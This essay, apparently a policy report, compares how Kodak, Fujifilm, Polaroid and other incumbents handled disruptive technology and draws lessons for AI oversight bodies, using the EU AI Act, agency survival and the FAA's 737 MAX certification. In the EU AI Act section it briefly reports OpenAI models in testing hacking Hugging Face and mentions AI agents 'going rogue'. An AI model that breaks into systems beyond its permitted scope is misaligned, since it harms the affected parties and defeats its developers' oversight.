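Kodak tried to diversify long before it had to. It brought out an excellent office copier in 1975 and had over half of the market for high-volume machines by 1978. But the threat prompted Xerox, the market leader, to overhaul the way it developed products. Xerox also had far more salespeople and technicians, and by 1984 Kodak's share was below 20%. In 1988 Kodak borrowed heavily to buy the pharmaceutical company Sterling Drug for $5.1 billion, hoping to turn some of the 500,000 chemical compounds from its film research into medicines. Several drug companies then merged, which left Kodak's research budget small by comparison.

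By 1991 the health division was bringing in about a quarter of Kodak's earnings. But George Fisher, who became chief executive in 1993, found that only film generated much cash, and that it could not also support the other businesses. In 1994 Kodak sold the Sterling businesses and spun off its chemical subsidiary to concentrate on photography. Film sales peaked about six years later.

Fujifilm made some of the same moves at better times. In 1962 it set up Fuji Xerox, a copier business it owned equally with Xerox's British affiliate, so it was earning money from Xerox's technology while Kodak was competing against it. The Shashi's *Fujifilm Holdings*, a short company history, reports that Fujifilm started restructuring in 2004, after film peaked. The company cut about 5,000 jobs, kept spending about ¥200 billion a year on research, and listed its technologies to look for other uses for them.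 It moved into cosmetics in 2007 and bought a drug maker, Toyama Chemical, in 2008.

Kodak entered pharmaceuticals twenty years before Fujifilm bought Toyama, and left before it needed the income. Two companies are too few to separate the effect of patience from the effects of debt, competitors and luck, so the comparison doesn't show that Kodak should have been more patient. Business schools might now teach Kodak as the success if the heart failure drugs from Sterling, its pharmaceutical subsidiary, had done better in clinical trials.

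Neither company kept much of its original business. Photographic products made up 60% of Fujifilm's sales and two-thirds of its profit in 2000, according to a company announcement in Digital Imaging Reporter. Harvard Digital Data Design Institute's *Fujifilm* reports that film had fallen to 1% of sales by 2011. Fujifilm still made film, and Komori spoke of a "social responsibility" to do so. Kodak came out of bankruptcy in 2013 as a much smaller company that sold mainly commercial printing products, and its British pension plan took over the consumer film business.

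### Why cameras could not replace film

Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's digital division from 1997 to 2003, argues in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that Kodak's managers understood the threat from digital photography well enough. Their difficulty was that a very profitable chemical business was giving way to an electronics business in which almost anyone could compete.

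Factories made colour film by coating a five-foot-wide roll of plastic with up to 24 layers of chemicals. The roll moved at 300 feet a minute in the dark, and each layer had to have a precise thickness. Only Fujifilm and the European company Agfa-Gevaert could do this well enough to challenge Kodak seriously. But digital cameras used general-purpose electronics that suppliers sold to anyone, so a good engineer could buy the parts and put a camera together. Kodak also lost the business model that its founder had worked out in the 1890s, which was to sell cameras cheaply and make the profit on film.

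Shrinking the old business was difficult too, because a film factory costs almost as much to run at half capacity as at full capacity. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $600 million a year and earns $4 on each roll after paying for materials. It makes a profit of $600 million at 300 million rolls a year and breaks even at 150 million. If sales start at 300 million and fall by 10% a year, they reach the break-even point after 6.6 years. If they fall by 25% a year, they reach it after 2.4 years. PetaPixel's *Why Kodak Died and Fujifilm Thrived* (2018) puts the actual fall at 20% to 30% a year once it was under way.

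Shih is defending his own record, and Vinokurova and Kapoor interviewed him, so the two accounts are not fully independent. There is also evidence of reluctance at Kodak. When Sasson's supervisor asked in the late 1970s whether work on the digital camera should continue, the head of the division replied, "Yes, and I hope you will fail." Vinokurova and Kapoor say managers later tried to postpone the change in their most profitable markets, which fits the economists' idea of cannibalisation.

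But low margins, unlike reluctance, can explain why Kodak struggled even though it sold more digital cameras in the United States than any other company in 2004 and 2005. Its digital photography business had only broken even in 2003. Shih adds that Sony and Panasonic, which had no film business to protect, also lost their edge in televisions once rivals could buy the main components ready-made. Phones with built-in cameras later took most of the market Kodak had won.

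### Surviving with a worse machine

Some incumbents have kept their customers even though a new company's technology was better. They had complementary assets, which are the other things a company needs to profit from a technology, such as distribution, a brand or a repair service. *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction* (Tripsas, 1997) examines the role of these assets in the typesetter industry between 1886 and 1990.

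Typesetters are machines that prepare text for printing. The early ones cast each line of type in hot metal. The industry then moved to machines that exposed letters onto photographic paper, then to machines that formed them on a cathode-ray tube, and finally to laser machines. Each change made much of the incumbents' engineering knowledge obsolete. The incumbents invested in the new technology, and several survived even though the machines they built tended to be inferior to those of new entrants.

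Typefaces did much to protect the incumbents, which owned large libraries that had taken many years to build. Printers wanted the typefaces they already used. Suppose a new company's machine would save a publisher $20,000 a year but could not reproduce the typefaces in its books, and redesigning the books would cost $150,000. The publisher would need seven and a half years to recover that cost, and by then the incumbent might have a better machine.

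Complementary assets protect an incumbent only while customers of the new technology still need them. Kodak had a superb network of shops where customers bought film, dropped it off for developing and collected their prints. Digital cameras needed no film, and the phones that followed let people share pictures without printing them. Kodak's brand still helped to sell cameras, but most of its other complementary assets lost their value, as did its expertise in film chemistry. Typesetter makers were luckier because laser printers need typefaces, just as hot-metal machines did.

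Legal authority is an oversight body's closest equivalent to a typeface library. A drug company may have far better scientists than the regulator, but it still needs the regulator's permission to sell a medicine. The regulator can therefore survive even when its expertise falls behind. Customers of a typesetter maker with poor machines still got the typefaces they wanted, but patients don't necessarily benefit when a regulator survives this way.

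### Separate units and ambidextrous organisations

Christensen advised incumbents to put a disruptive technology in a separate unit, away from managers who would always find a better use for its money. He said the unit should be small enough for small orders to matter and free to look for its own customers.

IBM's personal computer is the classic example. The company's computing division, used to large and expensive systems, had repeatedly failed to design a personal computer at a competitive price. *Organisational Responses to Discontinuous Innovation* (Macher and Richman, 2004) describes how the chief executive, Frank Cary, then gave the job to a project manager, Don Estridge, in May 1980 and had him report directly to Cary. Senior executives could attend Estridge's progress meetings but could not give him instructions. His team broke with IBM's usual practice by buying the main components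 from outside companies, including Intel and Microsoft, and had a computer on sale in 15 months.

The IBM PC sold so well that the team could not keep up with demand, and Cary's successors moved the project back into the computing division. Some managers there thought a low-margin product was beneath IBM, and other divisions feared it would take their sales. IBM lost its lead to companies such as Compaq and Dell, while much of the profit went to Intel and Microsoft.

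Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman recommended a different arrangement, the ambidextrous organisation, in which the old and new businesses have separate staff, processes and cultures but their heads belong to the same senior team. The separation protects the new business from the old one's habits. The shared leadership gives it access to the old one's cash, customers and expertise, which a fully spun-off company would lack.

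In *The Ambidextrous Organization* (2004), O'Reilly and Tushman compared 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by 15 business units in nine industries. More than 90% of the attempts in ambidextrous organisations succeeded. About a quarter succeeded when companies kept the work in existing departments, and none did when they gave it to cross-functional teams or to teams outside the normal structure that had little management support.

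Those differences are large, but with only 35 attempts spread over four structures, each group is small. The companies also chose their own structures, so a capable senior team might have both picked the ambidextrous one and succeeded for other reasons. This is hard to rule out in hindsight, because once people know an arrangement worked, they can easily remember it as well led and well integrated. An attempt can also produce a successful product without saving the company.

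Whether a study counts an incumbent as a success can depend on when it was written. Eight years before Kodak's bankruptcy, Macher and Richman included the company among three "success stories" of incumbents that had set up new units. Shih had protected a joint project with Intel from Kodak's bureaucracy by reporting directly to Fisher and keeping the project's budget out of normal reviews. The project, which put pictures from ordinary film on a disc in digital form, went from proposal to test markets in nine months. Macher and Richman warned that Kodak's story was unfinished and that three cases could not support broad conclusions. With the full history available, Vinokurova and Kapoor found that Kodak had failed despite doing much of what the research on ambidexterity recommends.

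A separate unit may be the wrong remedy for some changes. Harvard Business Review recommends an integrated organisation when a new technology alters how a product's parts fit together. At Kasper, which made chip-printing machines, a separate unit would not have helped the engineers see what Canon had changed. Separation probably helps most when the new work has to compete for money and attention inside the company, but it cannot make an unprofitable market profitable.

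### Keeping the organisation and giving up the work

Fujifilm survived by letting photographic film, its defining business, shrink to 1% of its sales. This counts as success for a company, because its shareholders want a return and mostly do not mind which product earns it. But Fujifilm largely stopped serving its original purpose of supplying photographers with film. If a drug regulator found new medicines too hard to assess and switched to certifying cosmetics, it would keep its staff and building, but patients would lose its protection.

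The regulator could not lawfully do this on its own. A legislature gives it powers and money for a stated purpose, and courts can overturn decisions that go beyond that purpose. It cannot use its budget to enter an easier field or drop the products that cost most to review, and it has to wait for the legislature to widen its mandate. Even public bodies that sell services have little freedom to change what they do. Christensen and Michael Raynor thought national postal services could have protected themselves by offering email. An expert consulted for King and Baatartogtokh's survey in MIT Sloan Management Review doubted it, because the executives who ran those services had very little control over prices or labour practices.

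Fujifilm kept its skills in chemistry and coating and looked for new uses for them. An oversight body, by contrast, has to keep its purpose and replace its skills. Fisher attempted roughly this at Kodak when he told staff, "Our business is pictures, not technology."

Kodak's failure may be less discouraging for oversight bodies than it looks. Its engineers learned to make good digital cameras, and customers bought them. The company failed because the new work earned too little to replace the profits from film, and a publicly funded agency does not have to make a profit. Like Kodak, though, an agency would have to pay for new skills while continuing its old work. A drug regulator, for example, would still have to review ordinary medicines. Whether an agency could afford both would depend on its legislature.

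Some incumbents survived by using the new technology in the work they already did. King and Baatartogtokh's survey includes cases where the innovation supported the incumbents' existing business. Banks that made business loans, for example, carried on lending after they adopted credit scoring, which uses a borrower's records to estimate how likely a loan is to go unpaid.

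## How do leaders' assumptions shape the response?

Like Kodak and Fujifilm, the American instant-camera maker Polaroid anticipated digital photography, but it went bankrupt in 2001, about ten years before Kodak. Its engineers had a promising digital camera by 1993, but its senior managers believed that a photography company makes its money on film, which the new camera didn't use.

### Polaroid's two beliefs

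Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, used Polaroid to study managerial cognition, roughly the beliefs managers use to decide what matters. Earlier researchers in their tradition had mostly blamed slow adaptation on how companies learn, since they tend to look for new ideas close to what they already know. Polaroid is a useful case because it learned the new technology well and still failed to profit from it.

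Polaroid's managers believed, among other things, that a research breakthrough creates its own market. *Polaroid*, a lecture by Davies for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), shows why they had reason to think so. Sales grew 23% a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s, though the company did little conventional market research. Its SX-70 camera of 1972 took eight and a half years and $500 million to develop. When Kodak entered instant photography in 1976, Polaroid forced it out and collected $925 million in damages.

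This belief made Polaroid quick to invest in digital research. It applied for patents on an electronic camera in 1980, according to The National, and set up a digital imaging group a year later. By 1989 digital imaging accounted for more than 40% of its research spending. The group first tried to build a digital camera that printed pictures on the spot, but neither the sensors nor the printing were good enough for a consumer product, so it dropped the printer. Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, in which Gavetti retells the story, describes the 1993 prototype as arguably the first megapixel camera for consumers.

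Polaroid's managers also believed that profit comes from consumables. The company sold cameras at or below cost and made its money on film. Suppose it sells an instant camera at cost and the owner buys ten packs of film a year for five years, at a profit of $5 a pack. Polaroid makes $250 from that customer, whereas a digital camera might bring in a profit of $50 once. A manager who compares the two will prefer the instant camera. But once customers have stopped buying film, an instant camera sold at cost makes no profit, so the digital camera's $50 is the better return.

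Polaroid's senior managers won the argument, and the digital group instead had to work on a digital X-ray machine, which failed. The company did not sell a digital camera until 1996, for roughly $3,000 to $5,000. By then, digital technology took up 66% of its research budget.

Leaders can hold a belief like this until their organisation is no longer able to act differently. Polaroid sold so few digital products that its accounts contained little evidence of what a good one could earn. In 1997 established products still brought in more than 90% of revenue, while digital imaging had lost $120 million to $130 million. Managers who already thought that only film was profitable probably took those figures as confirmation. Meanwhile Polaroid was losing its technical lead, and it had sold its microelectronics laboratory to MIT in 1993. By the time falling film sales might have changed the managers'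 minds, the company had missed its chance to move into digital products early.

Gavetti concludes that Polaroid failed because its managers refused to adapt their beliefs, but one case can hardly support so firm a conclusion. Kodak sold many digital cameras and made very little money on them. So Polaroid's managers were largely right about how much a camera could earn, and launching a digital camera in 1993 might not have saved the company. Their mistake was to keep comparing the camera's profits with film profits that were about to disappear.

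Gavetti distinguishes cognitive inertia, where leaders' assumptions keep a company from adapting, from action inertia, where the company lacks the necessary skills. An oversight body would need a different remedy for each. It can hire engineers if it lacks skills, but hiring them would not change its leaders' assumptions. Polaroid already had excellent engineers, and its senior managers overruled them.

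Losses sometimes force managers to reconsider. In *Managing the Future*, Yadav, Prabhu and Chandy quote an executive whose company kept to "beliefs that were shaped by our earlier successes" even though its planners and financial analysts were already following the numbers. Senior managers acted only after a long run of losses. A public agency has no sales to lose, so its leaders may never get such a clear signal.

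### What chief executives write about

Case studies like Polaroid's are prone to hindsight bias because researchers choose the case after they know how it ended. It is more reliable to follow many companies through the same change and measure what their leaders were thinking about beforehand. Sarah Kaplan did this for fibre optics, the glass fibres that carry calls and data as pulses of light.

In *Cognition, capabilities, and incentives*, Kaplan (2008) followed 71 communications firms over time. She compared their later investment in optical technology with the attention their chief executives gave it, the firms' existing capabilities and their incentives to invest. Each mattered separately, so the chief executive's attention explained some of the investment that capabilities and incentives did not.

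Kaplan could not interview dozens of chief executives about what they had thought years earlier, so she used their annual letters to shareholders. Researchers who use this method list the words that refer to a technology and count how often they appear in each letter. A 2,000-word letter with 30 words from the list for optical technology scores 1.5%. The letters are useful because companies publish them every year and cannot rewrite them once they know what happened.

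Eggers and Kaplan (2009) used the same approach in *Cognition and Renewal* to study when communications firms entered the market for fibre-optic products. They used a hazard-rate model, which estimates how likely a firm is to enter at a given time if it has not done so already. A common form is

$$h_i(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta_1 N_i(t) + \beta_2 O_i(t) + \cdots}$$

Here $h_i(t)$ is firm $i$'s rate of entry at time $t$, and $h_0(t)$ is the rate for a baseline firm. $N$ is the chief executive's attention to the new technology, $O$ is attention to existing technologies, and the dots stand for other characteristics such as the firm's size. Eggers and Kaplan found that firms entered sooner when their chief executives paid more attention to the new technology and the industry it affected ($\beta_1 > 0$), and later when they paid more attention to existing technologies ($\beta_2 < 0$).

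To see what such a result would mean, suppose a firm has a 10% chance of entering each year, and one more point of attention raises the chance by half, to 15%. The average wait then falls from ten years to just under seven. (These numbers are invented.)

None of this fully establishes that attention caused the investment. A chief executive who has already approved an optical project will probably mention optics in the next letter, before the spending is recorded. Measuring attention first and investment later reduces this problem but does not remove it. Large customers might also have been asking for optical equipment, which would have affected both the letter and the budget. Or a board that wanted to enter the market might have appointed a chief executive who was keen on it. The letters are also partly advertising, and public relations staff often help write them. A clean experiment would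 have to assign chief executives to companies at random.

The studies support the claim that two organisations with similar skills and incentives can respond at different speeds because their leaders pay attention to different things. They do not show that early entry leads to success. Many firms that invested eagerly in fibre optics lost a great deal of money when the telecommunications boom ended in 2001.

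### When leaders see a threat

Leaders who notice a new technology still have to decide whether it is good or bad news. Clark Gilbert's 2005 study of how newspapers responded to digital media distinguished resource rigidity, a failure to change where the money goes, from routine rigidity, a failure to change how people work once they have the money. Gilbert argued that managers overcome resource rigidity when, and only when, they see the change as a threat, but that seeing it this way makes routine rigidity worse.

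Frightened managers tend to keep control of decisions and rely on what they already know. Imagine a newspaper that has ignored the internet for years. When its owners see that classified advertising could disappear, they triple the online budget within months. But they put senior print editors in charge, and these editors publish the morning paper on a website and judge the result by whether it protects the printed edition. Hardly anyone has time to find out what online readers want.

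Describing the internet as an opportunity would not necessarily have helped, because according to Gilbert, managers seldom spend serious money on an opportunity while the old business is doing well. *Change in the presence of residual fit* (Gilbert, 2006), a later case study of one newspaper organisation, found that a company can see the internet as both a threat and an opportunity at once. A separate unit makes this easier. Senior managers fund the unit because they fear for the old business, while its staff look for new readers without having to defend the old paper.

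Researchers including Lorenz Graf-Vlachy tried to replicate Gilbert's 2005 study with German booksellers and European mobile telephone companies. FORRT's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*, an entry in an index of replications, records the outcome as mixed. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* explains that "threat" had combined whether managers expect a loss or a gain with how much control they think they have. Managers who expected a loss did release money, but only when they felt a medium degree of control. Managers who expected a gain could also release money if they felt in control, which contradicts Gilbert.

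*Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?* challenges the idea that threatened companies become rigid, arguing that companies facing a new technology are often rational, active and innovative in ways that other researchers have missed. Outsiders can find it hard to distinguish a sensible effort to get more out of an old product from a refusal to let it go.

The replication's version seems more useful for public bodies. If it applies to them, warnings about AI will free up the most money where officials think they can still do something about it, and officials who feel helpless may do very little. An agency might also get a larger budget after a sudden scare and spend it on more inspections of the old kind. However, these studies covered companies, and an agency usually has to persuade a legislature before it can move much money.

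### What policymakers assume about AI

The assumptions behind a law can quickly become outdated, as happened with the European Union's AI Act. When the European Commission proposed it in early 2021, about 18 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, its drafters were concerned with issues such as facial recognition. They aimed its safeguards at the riskiest uses of AI, an approach that works best if each system has a fairly definite use. A general-purpose model has many uses, from drafting letters to looking for security holes in software, so lawmakers revised the text to cover such models before adopting it in 2024.

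By 2026, some of the people who had voted for even the revised version thought it looked dated. Valérie Hayer, a member of the European Parliament, said that when it was adopted, "we couldn't even conceive of what AI is now able to do", The Indian Express reports, though she still thought the law had been ahead of its time. Gabriele Mazzini, one of its lead authors, complained instead that the goal had been to "pass the law and think about implementation later". That approach is reasonable only if there is enough time later to work out the implementation.

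Others involved in the law disagree with Hayer. In an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express, Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, said its drafters had correctly anticipated AI agents going rogue, but that he worried about enforcement. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the rules "fully fit for purpose". These views may be closer to Hayer's than they sound, since lawmakers can foresee a type of danger without predicting how soon or in what form it will arrive.

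They also disagree about when the danger begins. Benifei and three other members warned that the existing rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Regnier replied that regulators can enforce the Act from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. A law that applies only once a product is sold suits products that can do no harm before then, but the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing.

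Governments also start from different ideas of what AI is. Nagar and Eaves contrast this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when few governments doubted that they were dealing with an infectious disease. US President Donald Trump has said that regulation would hurt innovation and help China, although his administration is divided over AI safety. When Democratic Representative Lori Trahan proposed safety tests for AI models in the spring of 2026, some colleagues preferred to wait until after the November elections, in effect assuming that half a year would make little difference.

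In September 2026 senior European officials met outside Brussels to prepare a speech on the EU's priorities for the coming year. They left asking whether to tighten regulation or whether doing so would hurt Europe too much if other countries did not follow. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe could not unlock AI's potential without addressing its risks. French President Emmanuel Macron had a different emphasis in 2025, warning that if all the leading companies were American and Chinese, Europe might have the best regulations in the world but "we won't be regulating anything".

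British policymakers worried earlier than most about large-scale harms such as cyberattacks, and Nagar and Eaves say this concern led to the creation of the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models. The United Arab Emirates saw AI mainly as a way to industrialise, so it bought chips and appointed the world's first AI minister. Governments that expect job losses rather than catastrophes have focused on getting AI into use.

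A government that builds an organisation around one view of AI may then mostly collect evidence that bears on that view. A testing institute will learn what models can do in a cyberattack, and a ministry that promotes AI will learn how many firms have adopted it. Polaroid had a similar problem when it judged digital cameras using the accounts of its film business.

Leaders' public statements, like letters to shareholders, are an imperfect guide to what they believe. An EU official told AFP anonymously that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. An official in that position could expect rapid progress and still do little. Kaplan's finding that incentives matter separately from attention probably applies to governments too.

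Experts do not agree on a single forecast that officials could adopt instead. METR's estimate of how fast AI is improving depends heavily on the starting year. Over a two-year budget, the length of task that models can complete would grow about 13-fold at the rate measured since 2019 and about 295-fold at the rate measured since 2024. Naam doubts that such rates carry over to real work, and researchers who regard AI as a normal technology expect it to spread through the economy over decades. Nagar and Eaves add that the technical information reaching many governments may be months or even years old. Officials who rely on it would tend to underestimate progress when it is fast.

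### The cost of guessing wrong

Nobody knows how fast AI will improve, so it helps to compare the harm from wrongly expecting fast progress with the harm from wrongly expecting slow progress. Progress here counts as fast if AI systems change substantially in less time than an oversight body needs to change its rules and retrain its staff, and slow otherwise.

| | Progress turns out slow | Progress turns out fast |
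|---|---|---|
| **Leaders assume slow progress** | Ordinary hiring and reviews keep up, and little money goes to waste. | Rules and skills are out of date when people need them. Harm goes unnoticed or continues for years. Much of this is permanent. |
| **Leaders assume fast progress** | Specialists have too little to do, and rules written for systems that do not exist delay useful products. Leaders can undo most of this if they planned for it. | The body has staff and powers in time, though it may have prepared for the wrong danger. |

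A simple calculation shows why a body might prepare for fast progress that it does not expect. Let $p$ be the probability of fast progress, $C$ the cost of preparing, and $L$ the loss that preparation would prevent if progress is fast. Preparing is worthwhile on average when

$$pL > C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose an agency can hire and train a team of AI specialists for €20 million, and the team would prevent €400 million of harm if progress is fast. Hiring the team makes sense if the probability of fast progress is above 5%. A strict licensing rule that would prevent the same harm but cost €300 million in delayed products makes sense only if the probability is above 75%. An official who thinks the probability is 30% should hire the team and hold off on the rule.

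Officials know none of these numbers precisely, and $L$ is the hardest to estimate because it may involve events that have never happened. The calculation also assumes the decision is final, although officials can often change course. An agency that hired too many specialists can move them to other work, and a legislature can put an expiry date on a rule. A legislature can also relax a law before it fully applies, as the EU did when it postponed some of the AI Act's most important rules for high-risk uses.

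Excessive caution can also do permanent harm, though. If a regulator holds back a safe medical device for three years, approving it later does not make up for the years patients went without it. Companies that move abroad may not return, which is close to Macron's fear. Europe's position is weak evidence for that fear, because Europe was already behind the United States and China before regulators could enforce the AI Act.

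Assuming progress is slow when it is fast is generally harder to correct than the opposite mistake. Officials can change their minds in a day, but their agency may then need three years to get new powers and trained staff, and it will lag behind the technology during that time. According to The Indian Express, safety experts have also warned that oversight will become harder to impose as AI spreads. By the time the agency is ready, hospitals, banks and government departments may depend on systems that it would have restricted if it had looked at them earlier.

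Nagar and Eaves recommend that institutions plan for several scenarios, including both rapid and slow adoption of AI, so that they are ready if their main expectation is wrong. RAND, an American research organisation, has run many such exercises. They cost little compared with most of the mistakes in the table, but they do not guarantee that an institution will respond. Polaroid spent the 1980s preparing for electronic cameras, yet its senior managers still rejected one that their own engineers had built.

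## How have public oversight bodies fared in earlier technological changes?

A public agency is usually funded again the following year even if its leaders misjudge a new technology as badly as Polaroid's did. Its money comes from taxes or compulsory fees, and its powers come from a statute that stays in force until lawmakers repeal it. It also has no competitors, so a drug maker that dislikes its national regulator cannot apply to a different one.

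Oversight bodies need protection from closure, because a regulator that could be shut down for angering a large company would be a poor regulator. But this protection also lets agencies that no longer work well survive a technological change, so the number that survive is a poor guide to how many are still effective.

### How often agencies close

Many political scientists used to think that government agencies hardly ever close. Much of the evidence came from Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), which traced 175 organisations that existed inside US executive departments in 1923. By 1973, 27 of them (about 15%) had closed, or roughly one in 300 each year.

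Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found a much higher closure rate than Kaufman's. Of the 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, 251 had closed by the end of that period. That is 59%, the figure given in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis's article prints 62%. The agencies had existed for a combined 6,550 years, so about one in 26 closed each year. If both rates were constant, half of any group of agencies would be gone after about 200 years in Kaufman's data and 18 years in Lewis's.

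Much of the gap comes from how the two men chose their agencies. Suppose a government creates 100 agencies in the 1930s and closes 60 of them by 1970. A researcher who compares a list from 1923 with one from 1973 will see the 40 survivors and miss the 60 that closed. Kaufman also left out independent commissions, which may be less durable than bodies inside a department. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) adds that most of the organisations Kaufman studied carried out core functions of the state, and that he readily admitted his selection favoured continuity.

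Lewis's agencies were all fairly young. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) found that the risk of closure peaks about five years after an agency starts work. So an old regulator's risk is probably lower than one in 26 per year, but higher than Kaufman's figure implies.

Closing an agency doesn't always end its work. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if the government had abolished it along with all its functions, but also if it had a new name, a new location and a changed set of functions, in which case many of the staff may have carried on with much the same work. When Republicans won control of Congress and targeted three scientific agencies in 1995, they eliminated the Bureau of Mines and most of its functions. They also ended the National Biological Service as an independent agency, but most of its people and duties moved to the US Geological Survey.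 The 59% may therefore include agencies whose work largely continued, and nobody has a comparable count of only those whose functions ended.

Politics explains many of the closures. According to Lewis, an agency's risk of termination is about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when it began. The risk roughly doubles when one party controls both the presidency and Congress. Agencies created by statute are about half as likely to close as those created by executive action. Boin and colleagues found that, among 63 bodies set up in the first years of Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, those created by law lasted 37 years on average, while those created by executive or departmental order lasted less than nine. The importance of party is less clear in their data, because Roosevelt's own party closed 83% of the bodies that ended.

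Lewis's model has no variable for how well an agency does its job. He argues that performance is hard to separate from politics anyway. When a scandal hit the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender, in the early 1950s, both parties agreed that outsiders had influenced its loans, but Democrats wanted to reorganise it and Republicans wanted to abolish it.

An agency can also outlast the technology it was created for. Congress set up the Federal Helium Reserve in the 1920s to supply a fleet of airships, as Boin and colleagues note, and did not decide to get rid of it until the 1990s. The Bureau of Mines survived for more than twenty years alongside a newer agency with the same mine safety mission, then lost its funding and more than 1,200 employees within three months.

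Supporters outside the government can help an agency survive. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four* (2012) compares four agencies that Congress tried to eliminate in the 1980s and 1990s. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on new technology since 1972. It failed to eliminate the National Endowment for the Arts, which had an active network of supporters. Relying on outside support is a problem for a regulator, because the best-organised people in its field are usually the companies it regulates.

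The evidence does not clearly show that public agencies outlive companies. Glor (2013) screened 33 published studies of how often organisations die, in two rounds, and kept 21. She expected private companies to have the highest average death rate, but the US federal government did. A government reorganisation can count as a death in such figures, so they may exaggerate how much public work has stopped. Still, regulators have less reason to assume they will survive than older research implied.

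### Four ways for rules to change

Agencies usually stay open while their rules, or the effects of those rules, change. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, distinguish four ways this happens. Drift means that unchanged rules come to have a different effect. In their example from Japan, the governing party left the electoral districts unchanged as people moved to the cities, so rural votes came to count for more. Layering means adding new rules to the old ones, conversion means using an existing rule for a new purpose, and displacement means replacing an old rule with a new one.

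Hacker (2004) shows in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* that people may bring about drift on purpose, even when it looks like neglect. In 1974 Congress passed a law on workplace benefits with a clause, hardly noticed at the time, that exempted health plans from state regulation if the employer paid for care directly. Employers rushed to set up such plans, which put more and more workers beyond the reach of state governments, by then the main source of efforts to extend health cover. To keep the exemption, employers only had to stop Congress from changing the clause, which was much easier than persuading it to pass a new law.

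Both works are meant to predict which path a rule will take, based on whether opponents can block a new law and how much room the existing rule leaves for interpretation. Mahoney and Thelen adapted their scheme from Hacker's, but the two schemes differ on all four combinations of these conditions.

| Can opponents block a new law? | Does the rule leave much room for interpretation? | Hacker expects | Mahoney and Thelen expect |
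|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Conversion | Drift |
| Yes | No | Drift | Layering |
| No | Yes | Formal revision or repeal | Conversion |
| No | No | Layering | Displacement |

Hacker thinks that people who can block a new law often cannot block a new use of an old one, so reformers who fail in the legislature turn to whatever flexible rules they already have. Mahoney and Thelen think that the power to block a new law usually extends to how officials apply existing rules, but they also describe a case that seems to favour Hacker. In 1964, opponents made sure that the new Equal Employment Opportunity Commission was extremely weak. Its staff then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and the judges' broad readings of the law produced one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

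### Capture and ceremony

Researchers have described two common ways an agency can lose its function on any of these paths. One is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because they can use it to keep out competitors.

Unequal stakes make capture likely even if nobody takes a bribe. Suppose a new rule would save 100 million people $10 each and cost ten companies $50 million each. The rule is worth having, because the public would gain $1 billion and the companies would lose $500 million. But hardly anybody will go to a day-long hearing to save $10, whereas each company can afford lawyers, engineers and former officials to argue against the rule. The agency's staff will hear the companies' case every week, and may also depend on the companies for technical information and for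 their next jobs. Over time they may come to see problems the way the companies do. Capture of this kind is hard to prove, since honest officials can also agree with a company because it is right.

Sociologists have argued since the 1970s that organisations such as schools and hospitals also win support in a ceremonial way, partly by having the departments, procedures and qualified staff that people expect. This matters most where outsiders cannot easily judge results. The expected procedures are not always the best way to get the work done, so managers tend to keep the official structure in good order and let staff sort out the real work informally. Insiders and outsiders both avoid close inspection, which would expose the difference and embarrass everyone, and assume that people are acting in good faith.

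The arrangement can work well if the staff are skilled and conscientious. It becomes dangerous for an oversight body when technology changes what the staff need to check. The agency may still hold the scheduled meetings and file the forms while people it does not supervise make the decisions that affect safety.

### Drift: aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft design before airlines can use it to carry passengers. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part, so the law has long allowed it to delegate some of the work to the manufacturer's employees. For many years the FAA appointed these employees individually, and they reported to it. Under a rule the FAA adopted in 2005, a manufacturer could select and manage them itself. Boeing began using this system in 2009.

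While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, an FAA office with a little over 40 staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans early in the programme, and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

The Boeing 737 MAX was legally a new version of an aircraft the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger and sat further forward than on earlier 737s, which affected how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight, although it relied on a single sensor to measure the aircraft's angle. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know about the change when they agreed in 2016 to leave MCAS out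 of the pilots' manual.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered flight-control software on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. A few weeks later, analysts at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that, without a fix, the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA sent pilots a warning and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so.

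The FAA had full legal authority to refuse to certify the aircraft or to ground it after the first crash, but it lacked information and the capacity to look for it. A review panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators concluded in 2019 that FAA staff had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. The independence of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA was also in doubt. In a 2016 Boeing survey, which a House of Representatives committee published in its investigation, 39% of respondents in this group reported potential undue pressure. In its final report in 2020, the committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy as well as "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA.

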